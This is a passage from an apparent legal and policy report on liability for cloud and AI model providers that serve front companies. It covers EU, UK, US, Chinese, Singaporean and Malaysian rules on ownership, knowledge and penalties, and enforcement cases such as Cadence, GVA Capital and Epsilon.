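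This is close to a rule about hidden controllers, and it resembles the American rule on computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. It is hard to apply because an ownership chart can't show whether it has been broken. The Kazakh subsidiary's chart would show a Russian parent, even though the provider may lawfully serve the subsidiary, and the unrelated company's chart would show nothing suspicious.

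The biggest gap is that Article 5n does not prevent a provider from selling model access to an individual in Russia. If that person passed the model's answers to an employer, the provider would arguably be supplying the employer indirectly, but would be unlikely to notice from one ordinary account.

The EU also expects providers to watch their own foreign subsidiaries. The Commission considers that selling to Russian companies through a subsidiary outside the EU could break the ban. The Council of the EU (2024) says in the preamble to a June 2024 amendment that EU companies should make their "best efforts" to stop foreign companies they own or control from undermining the sanctions. This means adopting policies and controls that are feasible given the EU company's size and its influence over the foreign company. An EU provider whose Dubai subsidiary rented chips to a Russian company would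 struggle to show such efforts if it had never asked the subsidiary about its customers.

None of this applies to Chinese customers, so Article 5n would not have stopped a European data centre from making the kind of deal Tencent made in Japan.

### Who counts as owned or controlled

The EU has a separate ownership test for listed parties, the people and companies whose assets it has frozen. Nobody may make "funds or economic resources" available to them, directly or indirectly. In its guidance on sanctions, the Council of the EU (2024) treats a company as owned by a listed party that holds 50% or more of it. The July 2024 update extended the threshold to include a stake of exactly half, according to Akin's *EU Publishes New Best Practices Guidance* (2024). Holdings of different listed parties are added together, so if one has 30% and another has 25%, they in principle own the company.

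Control alone can lead to the same result. The Council's criteria for control include the power to appoint most of a company's board, the right to use its assets, and a dominant influence exercised in practice, for example through a front company. If the Chinese group in the Singapore example were on the EU's list, its right to choose the sole director would be enough to establish control, so the provider would not have to decide between the 45% and 55% calculations. Anyone can rebut a finding of ownership or control with evidence about the particular case.

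The Council also lists situations that should prompt a closer look:

- a listed person has 40% of a company and every other shareholder has 10%
- a listed former owner can buy the company back on favourable terms
- a listed owner sells shares close to the date of listing, even a few, and so drops below the threshold
- the new owner is a relative or former employee who paid an abnormally low price
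- an adviser or a minor shareholder has the final say over the business

The third situation describes the sale from 60% to 49% in the Singapore example, if the timing is suspicious. The last two are common signs of a front. But a provider would rarely see a share price or an adviser's contract unless it asked, and a front would have good reason not to volunteer them. The guidance also isn't binding. DLA Piper's *Changes to the EU Sanctions Best Practices* (2024) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what EU law means.

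It is uncertain whether rented computing counts as an economic resource. The Council defines making a resource available broadly, as giving someone full power to dispose of it, but excludes household supplies such as electricity and telephone lines because people consume them and can't pass them on. Storing family photographs on a rented server resembles using electricity, but a customer who can resell chip time, or sell a model trained with it, gets something of commercial value. Cautious providers will treat sales to the second kind of customer as prohibited.

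### Accepting that evasion may happen

EU law does not prescribe a standard identity check for these rules. The European Commission's *Circumvention and Due Diligence* (2024) calls assessing a business partner's beneficial ownership "a due diligence duty", but leaves each company to fit its checks to its risks. The minimum includes screening the beneficial owner and indirect parties, and asking what the transaction is for. For a cloud provider, that would mean checking the payer and any known client as well as the account holder.

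A company that breaks the sanctions is not liable if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was doing so. In June 2024 the EU clarified that a company cannot use this defence if it failed to make appropriate checks, including checks of public or easily found information. A provider that never looked up its customer in an open company register would therefore have a weak defence.

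Article 12 sets a different standard for taking part in evasion, which it forbids when a person acts "knowingly and intentionally". The Court of Justice held in *Afrasiabi* (2011) that those words cover someone who sets out to evade sanctions, and also someone who is aware that an activity may have that effect and accepts the possibility. The EU wrote this interpretation into the Russia sanctions in June 2024.

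Suppose a new Armenian company rents 50 chips from a Dutch provider, pays from a Russian-owned account and connects mostly from Moscow. A manager who notices this, suspects a front and renews the contract because the customer pays on time could meet the EU test for taking part in evasion. A manager who carelessly missed the signs would not, although the provider might still lose its defence to breaking the ban itself. The EU test is somewhat broader than the American one, which requires a fact to be at least highly probable.

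The front company also takes a legal risk. A 2024 directive requires EU countries to criminalise, among other conduct, giving false information to hide that a listed party is the ultimate owner of funds or economic resources, according to eucrim's *New Directive Criminalises Violation/Circumvention of EU Restrictive Measures*.

### The AI Act and the proposed cloud law

The EU's AI Act does not require model providers to identify their customers or their customers' owners. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

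The Act's voluntary code of practice comes slightly closer to requiring customer vetting. It mentions limiting API access to vetted users as one way to make a risky model safer. A provider could do this through a programme like Anthropic's Glasswing, or choose other safeguards that involve no vetting.

The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, but its ownership tests apply to cloud providers, not their customers. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes four assurance levels for cloud services sold to public bodies. The third requires the provider to be under EU ownership and control, with an exception for some approved countries, and the fourth removes that exception. None of the provisions the article describes requires providers to identify their customers.

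The second level could make American checks harder. A foreign-controlled provider would need measures to prevent foreign access to customer data and to avoid exposure to other countries' sanctions and trade controls. But under the November 2026 rule, an American-owned data centre in Germany that buys Nvidia chips must be ready to answer its supplier's questions about who its customers are. The two demands may be compatible if the answers concern only ownership and the data stays private, but lawmakers have not yet settled the text.

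### The British control test

The UK's Russia sanctions also forbid making funds or economic resources available to listed people and the companies they own or control. Regulation 7 of the Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 sets two tests for ownership or control, and meeting either is enough. The first is met if a person holds more than 50% of the shares or votes, or can appoint or remove most of the board. Unlike in the EU, an exact 50% stake is not enough by itself. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFSI, also does not normally add together the stakes of unconnected listed people, so the company with 30% and 25% owners might have its assets frozen in the EU but not in the UK.

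The second test is much broader. A person meets it if it is reasonable to expect that they could, if they chose, get the company's affairs conducted according to their wishes, "by whatever means", even if they hold no shares and have never given an order.

In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal read those words broadly. Two Russian banks were suing members of the Mints family, who argued that the case should stop because sanctioned people controlled one of the banks, which belonged almost entirely to Russia's central bank. The court let the case continue for other reasons. But it said that the test did not limit the means of control and could include political office, so Vladimir Putin might control every company in Russia. The judges thought that if this result was absurd, the government should change the wording.

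The High Court took a narrower view the next month in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*. Litasco, a Swiss trading company owned by Russia's Lukoil, claimed payment for oil, and the buyer argued that Putin controlled Litasco. The judge held that the test covers influence a person already has, not control that Putin could gain by using state power. The government also issued guidance that it does not presume a public official controls a private company merely because the company is based in the country where the official holds power.

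The narrower reading is more practical, because the broader one would require a provider to treat every company based in Russia as controlled by Putin. But the court's remarks in *Mints* were not needed for its decision, and neither they nor the guidance binds later courts. Even under the narrower reading, a provider must judge informal influence. For example, if a sanctioned businessman's former assistant runs a software company in Dubai, the provider needs to know whether the assistant still takes instructions from him.

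Breaking the freeze is a crime only if the supplier knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was dealing with such a company. But since June 2022, OFSI has been able to fine a supplier without proving either. It is debatable in Britain, as in the EU, whether rented computing is an economic resource.

### Real names in China

China requires more identity checks on ordinary users than the countries discussed above, and for a different purpose. Since 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required companies that provide internet access, phone lines, or publishing and messaging services to obtain users' real identities and refuse service to anyone who doesn't provide them. Since January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered text, images, audio and video) have required providers to verify users through a mobile number, an identity card number, a company registration code or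 a state identity service.

These checks make it easier for the authorities to trace a post or an AI-generated video to someone. A company's registration code can be used to find its registered shareholders, but not anyone who controls it by contract. This gap is important in China, where large internet groups have long used contracts to control companies whose registered shareholders are individuals. A provider could verify such a company correctly and find only the names of two or three founders.

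Real-name rules do not help a foreign provider much either. A Beijing reseller may know who its customers are, but Anthropic sees only the account registered abroad.

### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore has relied on its fraud law. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would ultimately use the equipment. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He said Singapore did not yet know whether the servers had gone further. He later said the servers in the case were worth about $390 million.

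Singapore's government has said it has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but won't accept companies using deception to get around them. Because the offence is deception, a Singapore company that openly told its supplier about a Chinese tenant would not have committed this kind of fraud, although the supplier might have to refuse the sale under US law. A front company is therefore easier to prosecute if it signed a false end-user statement than if nobody asked it for a statement.

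Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know, or have reason to suspect, that an item outside the official control list will be misused. The trade ministry said the measure closed a gap in its rules while it considered adding the chips to the list.

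A Malaysian export permit check could catch a false destination on a shipment of servers, but it would not catch a Chinese company that rents the same servers in Johor, because they never leave Malaysia. ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani therefore needed no Malaysian export permit, and the remaining control over such rentals is the American licence requirement.

| Jurisdiction | Service covered | Ownership test | Mental state required |
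|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ban on services to Russia | AI models, training platforms and rented AI chips | None; the customer's place of establishment, or benefit to a company in Russia | None, but a company that made proper checks and had no cause to suspect has a defence |
| EU, asset freezes | Funds and economic resources, arguably including computing | 50% or more, or control | As above |
| EU, evasion | Taking part in getting around either rule | None | Awareness that the activity may evade sanctions, and acceptance of that |
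| UK, asset freezes | Funds and economic resources, arguably including computing | More than 50%, or control, including expected influence | Knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect for a crime; none for a fine |
| China | Internet access, publishing, messaging and AI-generated content | None; the registered user or company | None; providers must check identity |
| Singapore | Goods obtained by false statements, including servers | None | Dishonesty or fraud |
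| Malaysia | Export and transit of American AI chips, but not rental | None | None for the permit; knowledge or reasonable suspicion for items off the control list |

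## When is a provider liable for serving a front company?

A provider in the EU that serves a front for a Russian company has a defence if it made proper checks and had no reason for suspicion. American sanctions law gives a provider no such defence against a civil penalty. Under other American laws, liability depends on what the provider's staff knew and, in most private lawsuits, on whether the provider meant to help.

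A provider is liable for serving a front company only if doing so breaks a rule that forbids dealing with the party behind the front or requires a licence for it. OpenAI and Google, for example, broke no export rule by selling to Chinese groups' Singapore units. The leading American cases on concealed customers concern chip design tools, car stereos, business software and investments. None involves rented AI chips or access to a model, so applying them to cloud and model providers takes some inference.

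### From strict liability to intent

| Mental state | Meaning | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The company did the forbidden thing, whatever it knew | Civil penalties under Treasury sanctions and for some unlicensed exports |
| Negligence | A careful company would have found out | The size of a penalty, and private claims where the company owed a duty of care |
| Reason to know | The company had facts that pointed to the truth | Sales to another country for resale in Iran |
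| Awareness of a high probability | Somebody at the company realised that the fact was very likely true | Export rules that require knowledge, including the November 2026 rule |
| Wilful blindness | The company believed the fact was probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it | Counts as knowledge, including in criminal cases |
| Intent | The company meant to break the law or help somebody else do so | Criminal charges and most claims of aiding and abetting |

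BIS relied on both strict liability and knowledge when it charged Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that sells tools for designing chips, with 61 violations (*Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, 2025). For three of them, BIS alleged no knowledge. Gaps in Cadence's systems had let the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron download its software after BIS put them on the Entity List. These downloads were violations even though Cadence had withheld the keys that unlock most of the software. A cloud provider could make a similar mistake by leaving an account open after the government lists its holder.

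The other 58 charges depended on knowledge, which the export regulations define as including "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact is true. BIS can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards what it knows or avoids finding out. In 2004, BIS proposed a lower standard in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor*, which would have included what a reasonable person would have known and replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not". The current definition keeps the older wording, so a company that was only careless can argue that it did not know.

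BIS's language in the Cadence order makes this argument harder to rely on. BIS accused Cadence's Chinese subsidiary of having "reason to know, or awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further due diligence". The second half of that phrase describes something close to negligence. Cadence settled, so no court had to decide whether that was enough for liability.

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a company is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning it, so failing to ask is not enough. The Hong Kong manufacturer in that case had copied a French company's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness, where a company knows only of a substantial risk, and from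 negligence, where it should have known of the risk but did not. Export law does not require deliberate avoidance, so a provider whose staff realise that a customer is very likely a front already has knowledge.

### The Treasury's 50% rule

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most American sanctions. It treats a company as blocked if blocked people or companies own 50% or more of it in total, directly or indirectly, even if the company isn't on a sanctions list. In the Singapore example, the Chinese group holds 55% of the Singapore company when every majority-owned link counts in full. If the Treasury blocked the group, the company would therefore be blocked the same day, and nobody would have to tell the provider.

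BIS copied this ownership test for its suspended Affiliates Rule, but that rule covers only foreign companies, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The Treasury's test also covers companies formed in the United States, so a blocked group could not escape it by forming a Delaware company. The Affiliates Rule would also impose strict liability. A company that did not know about an owner could ask for a smaller penalty but would have no complete defence, according to Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss*.

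The 50% rule depends on ownership, not control, but a provider can break sanctions even when that rule does not apply. Americans also may not provide services "to, or for the benefit of" a blocked person. If a blocked group paid a company in which it owned no shares to rent chips and train a model, the provider would arguably be serving the group. A provider can therefore be strictly liable for serving a front company even if a perfect ownership check found no link to a blocked person.

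The case of GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, shows the limits of the 50% rule. According to OFAC (2025), GVA's senior managers visited Suleiman Kerimov, the oligarch behind the Heritage Trust, at his estate in France in 2016 and persuaded him to invest $20 million in an American company. The money came through a Guernsey partnership called Prosperity. From then on, GVA dealt with Kerimov's nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, who passed on instructions from "the Investor".

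After the Treasury sanctioned Kerimov in April 2018, GVA asked a lawyer whether it could continue. The lawyer concluded that Prosperity was not blocked because no sanctioned person nominally owned half of it. OFAC said this was wrong because Kerimov kept an interest in Prosperity through the trust. Comsure's *Guernsey-based Prosperity Investments, LP, linked to OFAC $216 million fine* explains that the 50% threshold applies to companies, while any interest a blocked person holds in a trust can block the whole asset.

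The lawyer also warned that Kerimov must not be involved in any sale, directly or indirectly. GVA nevertheless tried to sell or distribute the investment three times, and on at least the first two it consulted the nephew. OFAC counted these attempts and an earlier transfer as four violations. It imposed the legal maximum, which was twice the value of each dealing:

| Dealing | Value | Maximum penalty |
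|---|---|---|
| Transfer to another company under the trust, 2018 | $18.5 million | $37 million |
| Attempted sale, 2019 | $20 million | $40 million |
| Attempted sale, 2020 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Attempted distribution of shares, 2021 | $18.5 million | $37 million |
| Total | $107 million | $214 million |

OFAC added about $2 million because GVA took 28 months too long to answer a subpoena fully. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *OFAC Imposes $216 Million Penalty on Silicon Valley Venture Capital Firm* that the penalty notice is neither a settlement nor an admission. But GVA's managers met Kerimov to secure the money, so they could hardly claim ignorance. A provider's sales staff would be in the same position if they negotiated with a blocked group's engineers and then signed a contract with a small company the group had suggested.

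### How a company comes to know

Founders rarely know a customer's hidden controller personally. More often, several employees each hold part of the evidence, as they did at Cadence. Between 2015 and 2020, its Chinese subsidiary sold or lent products worth $45.3 million to Central South CAD Center, an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 over supercomputers that the agency linked to nuclear weapons work.

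BIS did not list the name CSCC until June 2022, almost two years after Cadence had dropped the customer. A search for the name in the Entity List would have found nothing, but there was plenty of other evidence:

- CSCC's address in Cadence's records, 54 Beiya Road, did not exist, while 54 Deya Road was on the university's campus.
- Sales staff wrote invitation letters for CSCC's employees and addressed them to the university's computer school.
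- Technicians installed equipment on the campus, and one described it as a "military based campus".
- A credit manager reported in 2020 that there was "literally nothing about them in English". A colleague had found nothing in Chinese either.
- A vice-president wrote in 2016 that CSCC made chips for TianHe, the supercomputer series that had led BIS to list the university.

After the credit manager's report, Cadence discussed payment terms and then exported another $15.6 million of products to CSCC. The finance team treated CSCC's missing company history as a credit risk, and nobody passed it on as a possible sign of a front. A cloud provider could easily do the same, because its billing staff check whether a customer will pay, and a front with a rich controller pays on time.

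Cadence had one export control officer in the relevant period, and the government did not allege that this person knew these facts. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), a post on NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, explains the result through the "collective knowledge doctrine", which lets a court combine what different employees know and attribute it all to the company. The doctrine applies to knowledge of facts, not to intent, and it is disputed. In *United States v. SAIC* (2010), which the post cites, a federal appeals court refused to let a jury combine employees' partial knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

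The government's strongest evidence did not depend on the doctrine. In May 2015, Cadence's head of sales in China emailed colleagues telling them to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reports in *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* that staff in China also hid the customer's link to the university from the compliance team. Courts normally attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer when the employee is doing their job, so one such manager's knowledge could be enough to establish the company's.

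Liability is less clear when the evidence is in records that no employee has read. For example, a cloud provider's records might show that a Singapore customer's engineers connect from Shanghai every day. Awareness is a state of mind, so unread records would be weak evidence of it by themselves. They would be much stronger evidence if an employee had closed an automated alert without investigating, or if the provider had switched the alerts off to avoid receiving them.

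In January 2019, at Cadence's request, CSCC signed a letter stating that no prohibited user was involved. Neither BIS nor the prosecutors treated the letter as a defence. BIS's general guidance lets exporters rely on what a customer tells them unless there are red flags or a specific rule requires more. A customer's signature cannot resolve a red flag about the customer's own honesty, so the supplier needs evidence from another source, such as a public register, a site visit or the bank that made the payment.

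After dropping CSCC in September 2020, Cadence made a second mistake by transferring CSCC's software and designs to Phytium, a chip company that shared staff with CSCC, even though one employee called the two "the same customer". The export rules forbid a company from dealing further in items it knows were involved in an earlier violation. A cloud provider would have a similar problem if it closed a front company's account and then let a sister company take over the reserved chips.

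Cadence pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to pay more than $140 million in total. The civil penalty was about $95 million and the criminal penalties were nearly $118 million, but each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other.

### Sales through distributors and resellers

A supplier can also have reason to know about customers it has never dealt with. Epsilon Electronics, a California company, sold car audio equipment to a distributor in Dubai whose website suggested that it sold only in Iran. OFAC fined Epsilon about $4.1 million in 2014 for 39 shipments. In *Epsilon Electronics v. Treasury* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington held that OFAC did not have to prove that any stereo reached Iran, only that Epsilon shipped goods to Dubai with reason to know that the distributor meant them for Iran.

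The court did not accept OFAC's whole case, because OFAC had not explained why it discounted Epsilon's emails suggesting that the distributor intended the last five shipments for a shop in Dubai. These five mattered most to the penalty because OFAC had treated them as egregious, Epsilon having made them after receiving a cautionary letter from the agency. The court sent the penalty back to OFAC, and Epsilon settled for $1.5 million in 2018.

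The ruling bears directly on resale of model access. If a Dubai reseller advertised Claude accounts only in Persian and accepted only Iranian payment, a model provider could hardly say that it had no reason to know the access was going to Iran. If the reseller instead served fifty countries and had a few Iranian customers among thousands, its sales to Iran might still break sanctions, but its business as a whole would not show that the provider should have known about them.

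Microsoft's 2023 settlement with OFAC concerned software licences it sold in Russia and elsewhere through partners that dealt with the final customers. According to OFAC's enforcement release, the partners did not always give Microsoft complete or accurate information about those customers, and Microsoft did not obtain it another way. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations worth about $12.1 million, most of them involving blocked Russian companies or people in Crimea.

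Microsoft's screening also had gaps that better data from partners would not have fixed. It missed some names in Cyrillic script and companies majority-owned by blocked parties but not listed themselves. In one case, its systems rejected a possible subsidiary of a blocked Russian company, and employees in Russia arranged the orders under a different name. Microsoft reported the violations itself and paid OFAC about $3 million. BIS imposed a smaller penalty for related exports.

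The closest case to cloud computing is probably the 2021 settlement in which the German software company SAP agreed to pay the US Justice Department, OFAC and BIS more than $8 million in total over sales to Iran. Some of the cloud businesses that SAP had bought let more than 2,000 users in Iran reach services hosted in the United States. Separately, SAP's partners in countries including Turkey and the United Arab Emirates sold its software to companies they knew were Iranian fronts. SAP's own audits had recommended checking users' locations years before it did so. The case concerned ordinary business software, and the cloud users' connections revealed that they were in Iran, so it does not show how regulators would treat a well-hidden customer of an AI service.

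### What self-disclosure is worth

Knowledge matters even in a strict liability case, because it affects the penalty. OFAC's guidelines set a starting amount based on whether the case is "egregious", which depends heavily on what the company knew and did, and whether the company reported itself before the government found out. The legal maximum for each violation in 2025 was about $378,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever was greater. For an $80,000 invoice, the starting amounts would be:

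| | Company disclosed the violation | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $40,000 (half the value) | $100,000 (the value, rounded up on a fixed scale) |
| Egregious | $189,000 (half the maximum) | $378,000 (the maximum) |

Both amounts in the first row are also capped, at about $189,000 and $378,000 per violation. A provider that bills monthly could commit twelve violations a year with one customer. OFAC can close a minor case with a cautionary letter and no penalty, and probably would if a front company had thoroughly deceived the provider.

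The results of the cases fit this pattern:

| Company | Value of the dealings | Disclosed? | Amount paid or imposed | Amount as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $12.1 million | Yes | $3.0 million (OFAC only) | 0.25 |
| Epsilon | $3.4 million | No | $1.5 million | 0.4 |
| GVA Capital | $107 million | No | $216 million | 2 |
| Cadence | $45.3 million | No | Over $140 million | 3 |

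Disclosure does not explain the whole difference, because the companies that did not disclose had also behaved worse. GVA's managers and Cadence's sales staff knew whom they were serving. OFAC treated Microsoft's case as not egregious, so Microsoft would probably have paid less than twice the value of the transactions even if it had not disclosed them.

Reporting its own violations can also help a company avoid prosecution. O'Melveny contrasts GVA's penalty with the Justice Department's decision four days later not to prosecute the private equity firm White Deer, which had promptly reported sanctions violations it found at a company it had bought. Cadence did not report its own violations, and it received only partial credit for cooperating because it did not volunteer relevant messages or arrange interviews with certain employees in China. The court papers reflect a 20% reduction from the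 maximum fine.

A provider has to decide quickly whether to disclose a violation, because a disclosure counts as voluntary only if it comes before the government learns of the violation. Since the government may already be watching the hidden controller, the provider cannot know how much time it has. Disclosure also exposes its other accounts to investigation. In 2024, BIS made silence riskier by treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

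### Lawsuits by private parties

Someone harmed by a front company's activities might also sue the provider. For example, a hospital might sue if hackers attacked it from servers that a front company had rented. The main obstacle is that American courts seldom hold a supplier responsible for a customer's wrongdoing unless the supplier meant to help.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, alleging that they had aided terrorism by letting the group use their platforms and doing too little to remove it. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It said that aiding and abetting requires "voluntary, conscious, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and compared a passive supplier to someone who delivers mail that happens to help criminals.

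The Court also observed that the family had identified no duty requiring such companies to drop customers after discovering illegal use. If Congress or the Commerce Department made cloud providers identify the parties behind their accounts, a victim could cite a provider's failure to do so. But the Court suggested that breaking such a duty would not automatically amount to aiding the wrongdoer. The victim might therefore do better with a negligence claim under state law, if the court hearing it agreed that the duty protected people like the victim.

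In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers because its drug cartels were getting the companies' guns through rogue dealers. The Court accepted that the manufacturers knew of some illegal sales, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they took part in them. The manufacturers sold to distributors they did not control, and Mexico had not shown that they knew which dealers supplied the cartels. A model provider that sells through a large reseller is in a similar position until somebody tells it which of the reseller's customers are breaking the law.

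Providers received their strongest protection so far in March 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The Court overturned a verdict against Cox, an internet provider that had kept serving customers whose connections people used for piracy. Music companies had sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, and it had ended service for only 32 subscribers over piracy. A jury had awarded $1 billion. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for customers' copyright infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, so knowing about the infringement is not enough.

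Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too generous. She wrote that it would let a provider sell a connection, without liability, to a customer who admitted that another provider had cut him off for piracy. She would have let juries infer intent when a provider is practically certain that a particular customer will break the law. Cox would still have won under that test because the notices identified a connection, not the person using it. She compared a small internet company that buys capacity from Cox to the gun distributors in Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson.

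Her reasoning applies well to hidden controllers, since a provider that does not know who directs an account usually lacks the specific knowledge she would require. The majority's rule goes further in protecting providers but covers only copyright. A cloud provider could invoke it if a front company used rented chips to train a model on pirated books, but not in a terrorism case, because Congress has expressly allowed some of those suits to be based on aiding and abetting.

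The Court has also ended an older route for suing companies over human rights abuses abroad. On 23 June 2026, in *Cisco v. Doe*, it rejected a suit by members of the Falun Gong religious movement who said Cisco had helped China build a surveillance system. According to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, the Court held that neither the Alien Tort Statute nor the Torture Victim Protection Act allows private claims for aiding and abetting. Therefore, if a Chinese agency tracked a dissident with a model trained on rented American chips, the dissident could not sue the provider that rented out the chips for aiding and abetting under either statute.

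### Would Section 230 protect a provider?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else supplied. Its definition of an online service is broad enough to include many cloud companies, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York applied the law to the web host GoDaddy over a newsletter that a customer had published. If a front company posted defamatory articles on a rented server, the cloud provider would have a good defence.

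Section 230 would probably not protect a provider accused of renting chips to a prohibited customer, because the Treasury would be penalising it for supplying a service to a blocked party, not for publishing what that party wrote. Section 230 also does not limit federal criminal law, so it could not have stopped a prosecution like Cadence's. Nor does it cover intellectual property claims, which is why the defence played no part in the Cox case.

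A model provider has a weaker argument for Section 230 protection than a web host, because its model writes the answers. Section 230 protects a company against claims over other people's information, not over material it helped create. At the 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would not be protected. The Court did not settle what Section 230 covers. As the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains, it resolved the case on the same ground as *Taamneh*, and it sent the suit back to the appeals court to reconsider in light of that ruling. Providers could argue that a model only rearranges what the customer typed, but this is unconvincing when a one-line request produces a working program.

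### The Singapore customer at three moments

Suppose an American provider rents the Singapore company 1,000 H100 chips at its data centre in Malaysia for $1 million a month. The chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the provider needs a BIS licence if it knows that the company has a Chinese ultimate parent or trains models for a Chinese client. Suppose also that the Treasury has blocked the Chinese group, and that the group holds its 55% through X and Y.

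| Moment | Treasury civil penalty | Export violation based on knowledge | Criminal charge | Suit for aiding and abetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up with clean papers | Liable from the first day, probably with a small penalty or none | Not liable | No | No |
| Unexplained payment from the group | Liable, and increasingly at fault | Likely if staff notice and carry on without an answer | Possible if a manager deliberately avoids the answer | Very unlikely |
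| Warning from the government | Liable, probably for an egregious violation | Almost certain if service continues | Likely if staff know that continuing is illegal | Possible if the provider knows of a specific wrong and helps it succeed |

At sign-up, the provider has a genuine share register that lists X, Y and the founder as shareholders. The provider has already broken sanctions, because the group's 55% stake makes the customer blocked. But it has not broken the November 2026 rule, because it does not know about the group. OFAC would probably ask why the provider did not find out who owned X and Y, which together held most of the shares. If the provider had asked and received forged ownership charts, OFAC would have little reason to punish it.

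In the third month, one of the group's companies pays the invoice without explanation. The group might be a lender, but it might also be an investor, and possibly the ultimate parent, or a client, and possibly the party for whom the company trains its model. Being either the parent or that party could trigger the licence requirement. Once an employee notices the payment, the provider has a red flag to resolve. If the provider continues the service without asking about the payment, BIS could argue that it consciously disregarded what it knew. The payment alone may not show a high probability that the group has either role, but together with daily connections from Shanghai it probably would.

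Because the payer is blocked, an American provider must also freeze the funds and report them to OFAC within ten business days. Returning the payment would be another violation.

At the end of the sixth month, BIS writes to the provider that it suspects the company of acting for the group. The provider can no longer claim ignorance, but the legal effect depends on the letter. If the letter only describes a red flag, the provider could still clear the customer with good evidence. An "is informed" letter, like the one Anthropic received in June, creates a licence requirement, so the provider would break the rules by continuing service without a licence, even if the suspicion was wrong.

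Waiting can greatly increase the provider's penalty. If the provider investigated the payment, stopped the service and disclosed three months of violations, and OFAC treated the case as not egregious, the starting amount would be about $570,000 (three times $189,000). Suppose instead that the provider ignored both the payment and the warning, served the customer for a full year and disclosed nothing. If OFAC treated only the last six months as egregious, as it did with Epsilon's last shipments, the starting amount would be about $14.3 million (six times $378,000, plus six times $2 million). BIS could add its own penalty.

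### Does it help to ask fewer questions?

Under sanctions law, a provider is liable even if it does not ask who controls a customer, and its indifference may increase the penalty. Under export law, an exporter does not have to verify what a customer says unless there is a red flag or a specific duty to check. A provider that asks less may well know less, which gives a careless provider some protection. BIS's 2004 proposal would have reduced that protection.

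A provider loses this protection if it deliberately keeps itself ignorant. BIS warns exporters not to "self-blind" and treats a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor. The November 2026 rule also removes much of the benefit of not knowing for data centres. Jones Day explains that if an operator can't answer its chip seller's questions, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

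Asking customers questions can hurt a provider that ignores the answers. Cadence's credit checks became evidence against it because staff had found no visible sign that the customer existed and approved the sales anyway. A provider that collects ownership charts from 10,000 customers and reads none of them has paid for the checks and created a record of what it should have noticed. It would be better off asking low-risk customers fewer questions and making sure that somebody reads the answers.

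A provider that doesn't know who controls its customer is usually better protected in private lawsuits, because the claimant has to prove intent or at least specific knowledge. But these claims are so hard to win that a provider would be unwise to design its customer checks around them, particularly when not knowing could multiply a Treasury penalty.

Model providers have the weakest legal reason to ask who controls a customer. If the Singapore company bought only API access, and the group behind it was Chinese but not blocked, no general rule would require a licence, so what the provider knew or could infer from the unexplained payment would not matter under export law. Anthropic would still have reason to investigate the payment as a possible breach of its own terms.

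## What have banks and company registers learned about finding the real owner?

Banks have a much clearer duty than model providers to find out who owns a corporate customer. US banks mostly ask the customer. Many countries also make companies report their owners to a government register, which banks and sometimes the general public can search. Both methods help countries meet a Financial Action Task Force (FATF) standard, which requires that authorities be able to get accurate and timely information about who owns and controls a company. The anti-corruption centre U4 notes that the standard does not prescribe how authorities should get this information, and national systems differ a lot.

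### What US banks ask

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that fights money laundering, issued the main American rule in 2016 and gave banks until May 2018 to comply. When a company opens an account, the bank must identify every individual who owns 25% or more of it, directly or through other companies, and one individual who controls or manages it, such as the chief executive. At most four people can each own 25%, so the bank records between one and five people.

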